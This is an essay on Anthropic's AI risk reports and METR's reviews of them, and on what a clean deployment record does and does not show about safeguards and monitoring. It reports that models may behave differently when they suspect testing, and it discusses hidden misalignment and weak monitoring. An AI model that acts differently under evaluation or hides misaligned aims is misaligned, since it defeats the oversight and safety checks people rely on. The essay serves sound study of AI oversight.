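Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases, and METR's reviews of them show how outside critics weigh a good record against direct evidence about safeguards. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), citing both experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4.

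The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although METR found several of the supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This seems a reasonable use of a clean record. Weeks of heavy use would probably expose a model that often caused obvious harm, but they provide much less evidence about one that would do so rarely or only in unusual circumstances. Tests don't easily fill that gap because, as METR (2026) argued about the same report, a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, which makes the results harder to apply to deployment.

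In May, METR (2026) also reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that automated research posed very low risk. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, but didn't claim that the risk was high.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a more detailed structure. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret. Another is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, which the report supports partly with experience of earlier Anthropic models. Others concern the safeguards that would limit the harm.

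Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

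So METR accepted the conclusion but didn't treat the good record as showing that the safeguards worked. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the risk can be low without the record being good evidence for the safeguards. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able, it has a 30% chance of causing one within a year when the safeguards are useless, and none when they work. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 97% with useless safeguards and 100% with working ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the safeguards work. The estimate of low risk would also stop applying as soon as the company trained a much more capable model, while evidence from a direct test of the safeguards might partly carry over.

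Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, which in auditing terms is closer to inspecting documents than to re-performing the control. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much broader access to Anthropic's data for the November review of automated research.

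Better access may not be enough. Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims come closer to this, but "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" leave a reviewer little to check. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on it. METR had no document to check a model's intentions against, as a financial auditor can check a credit against an invoice.
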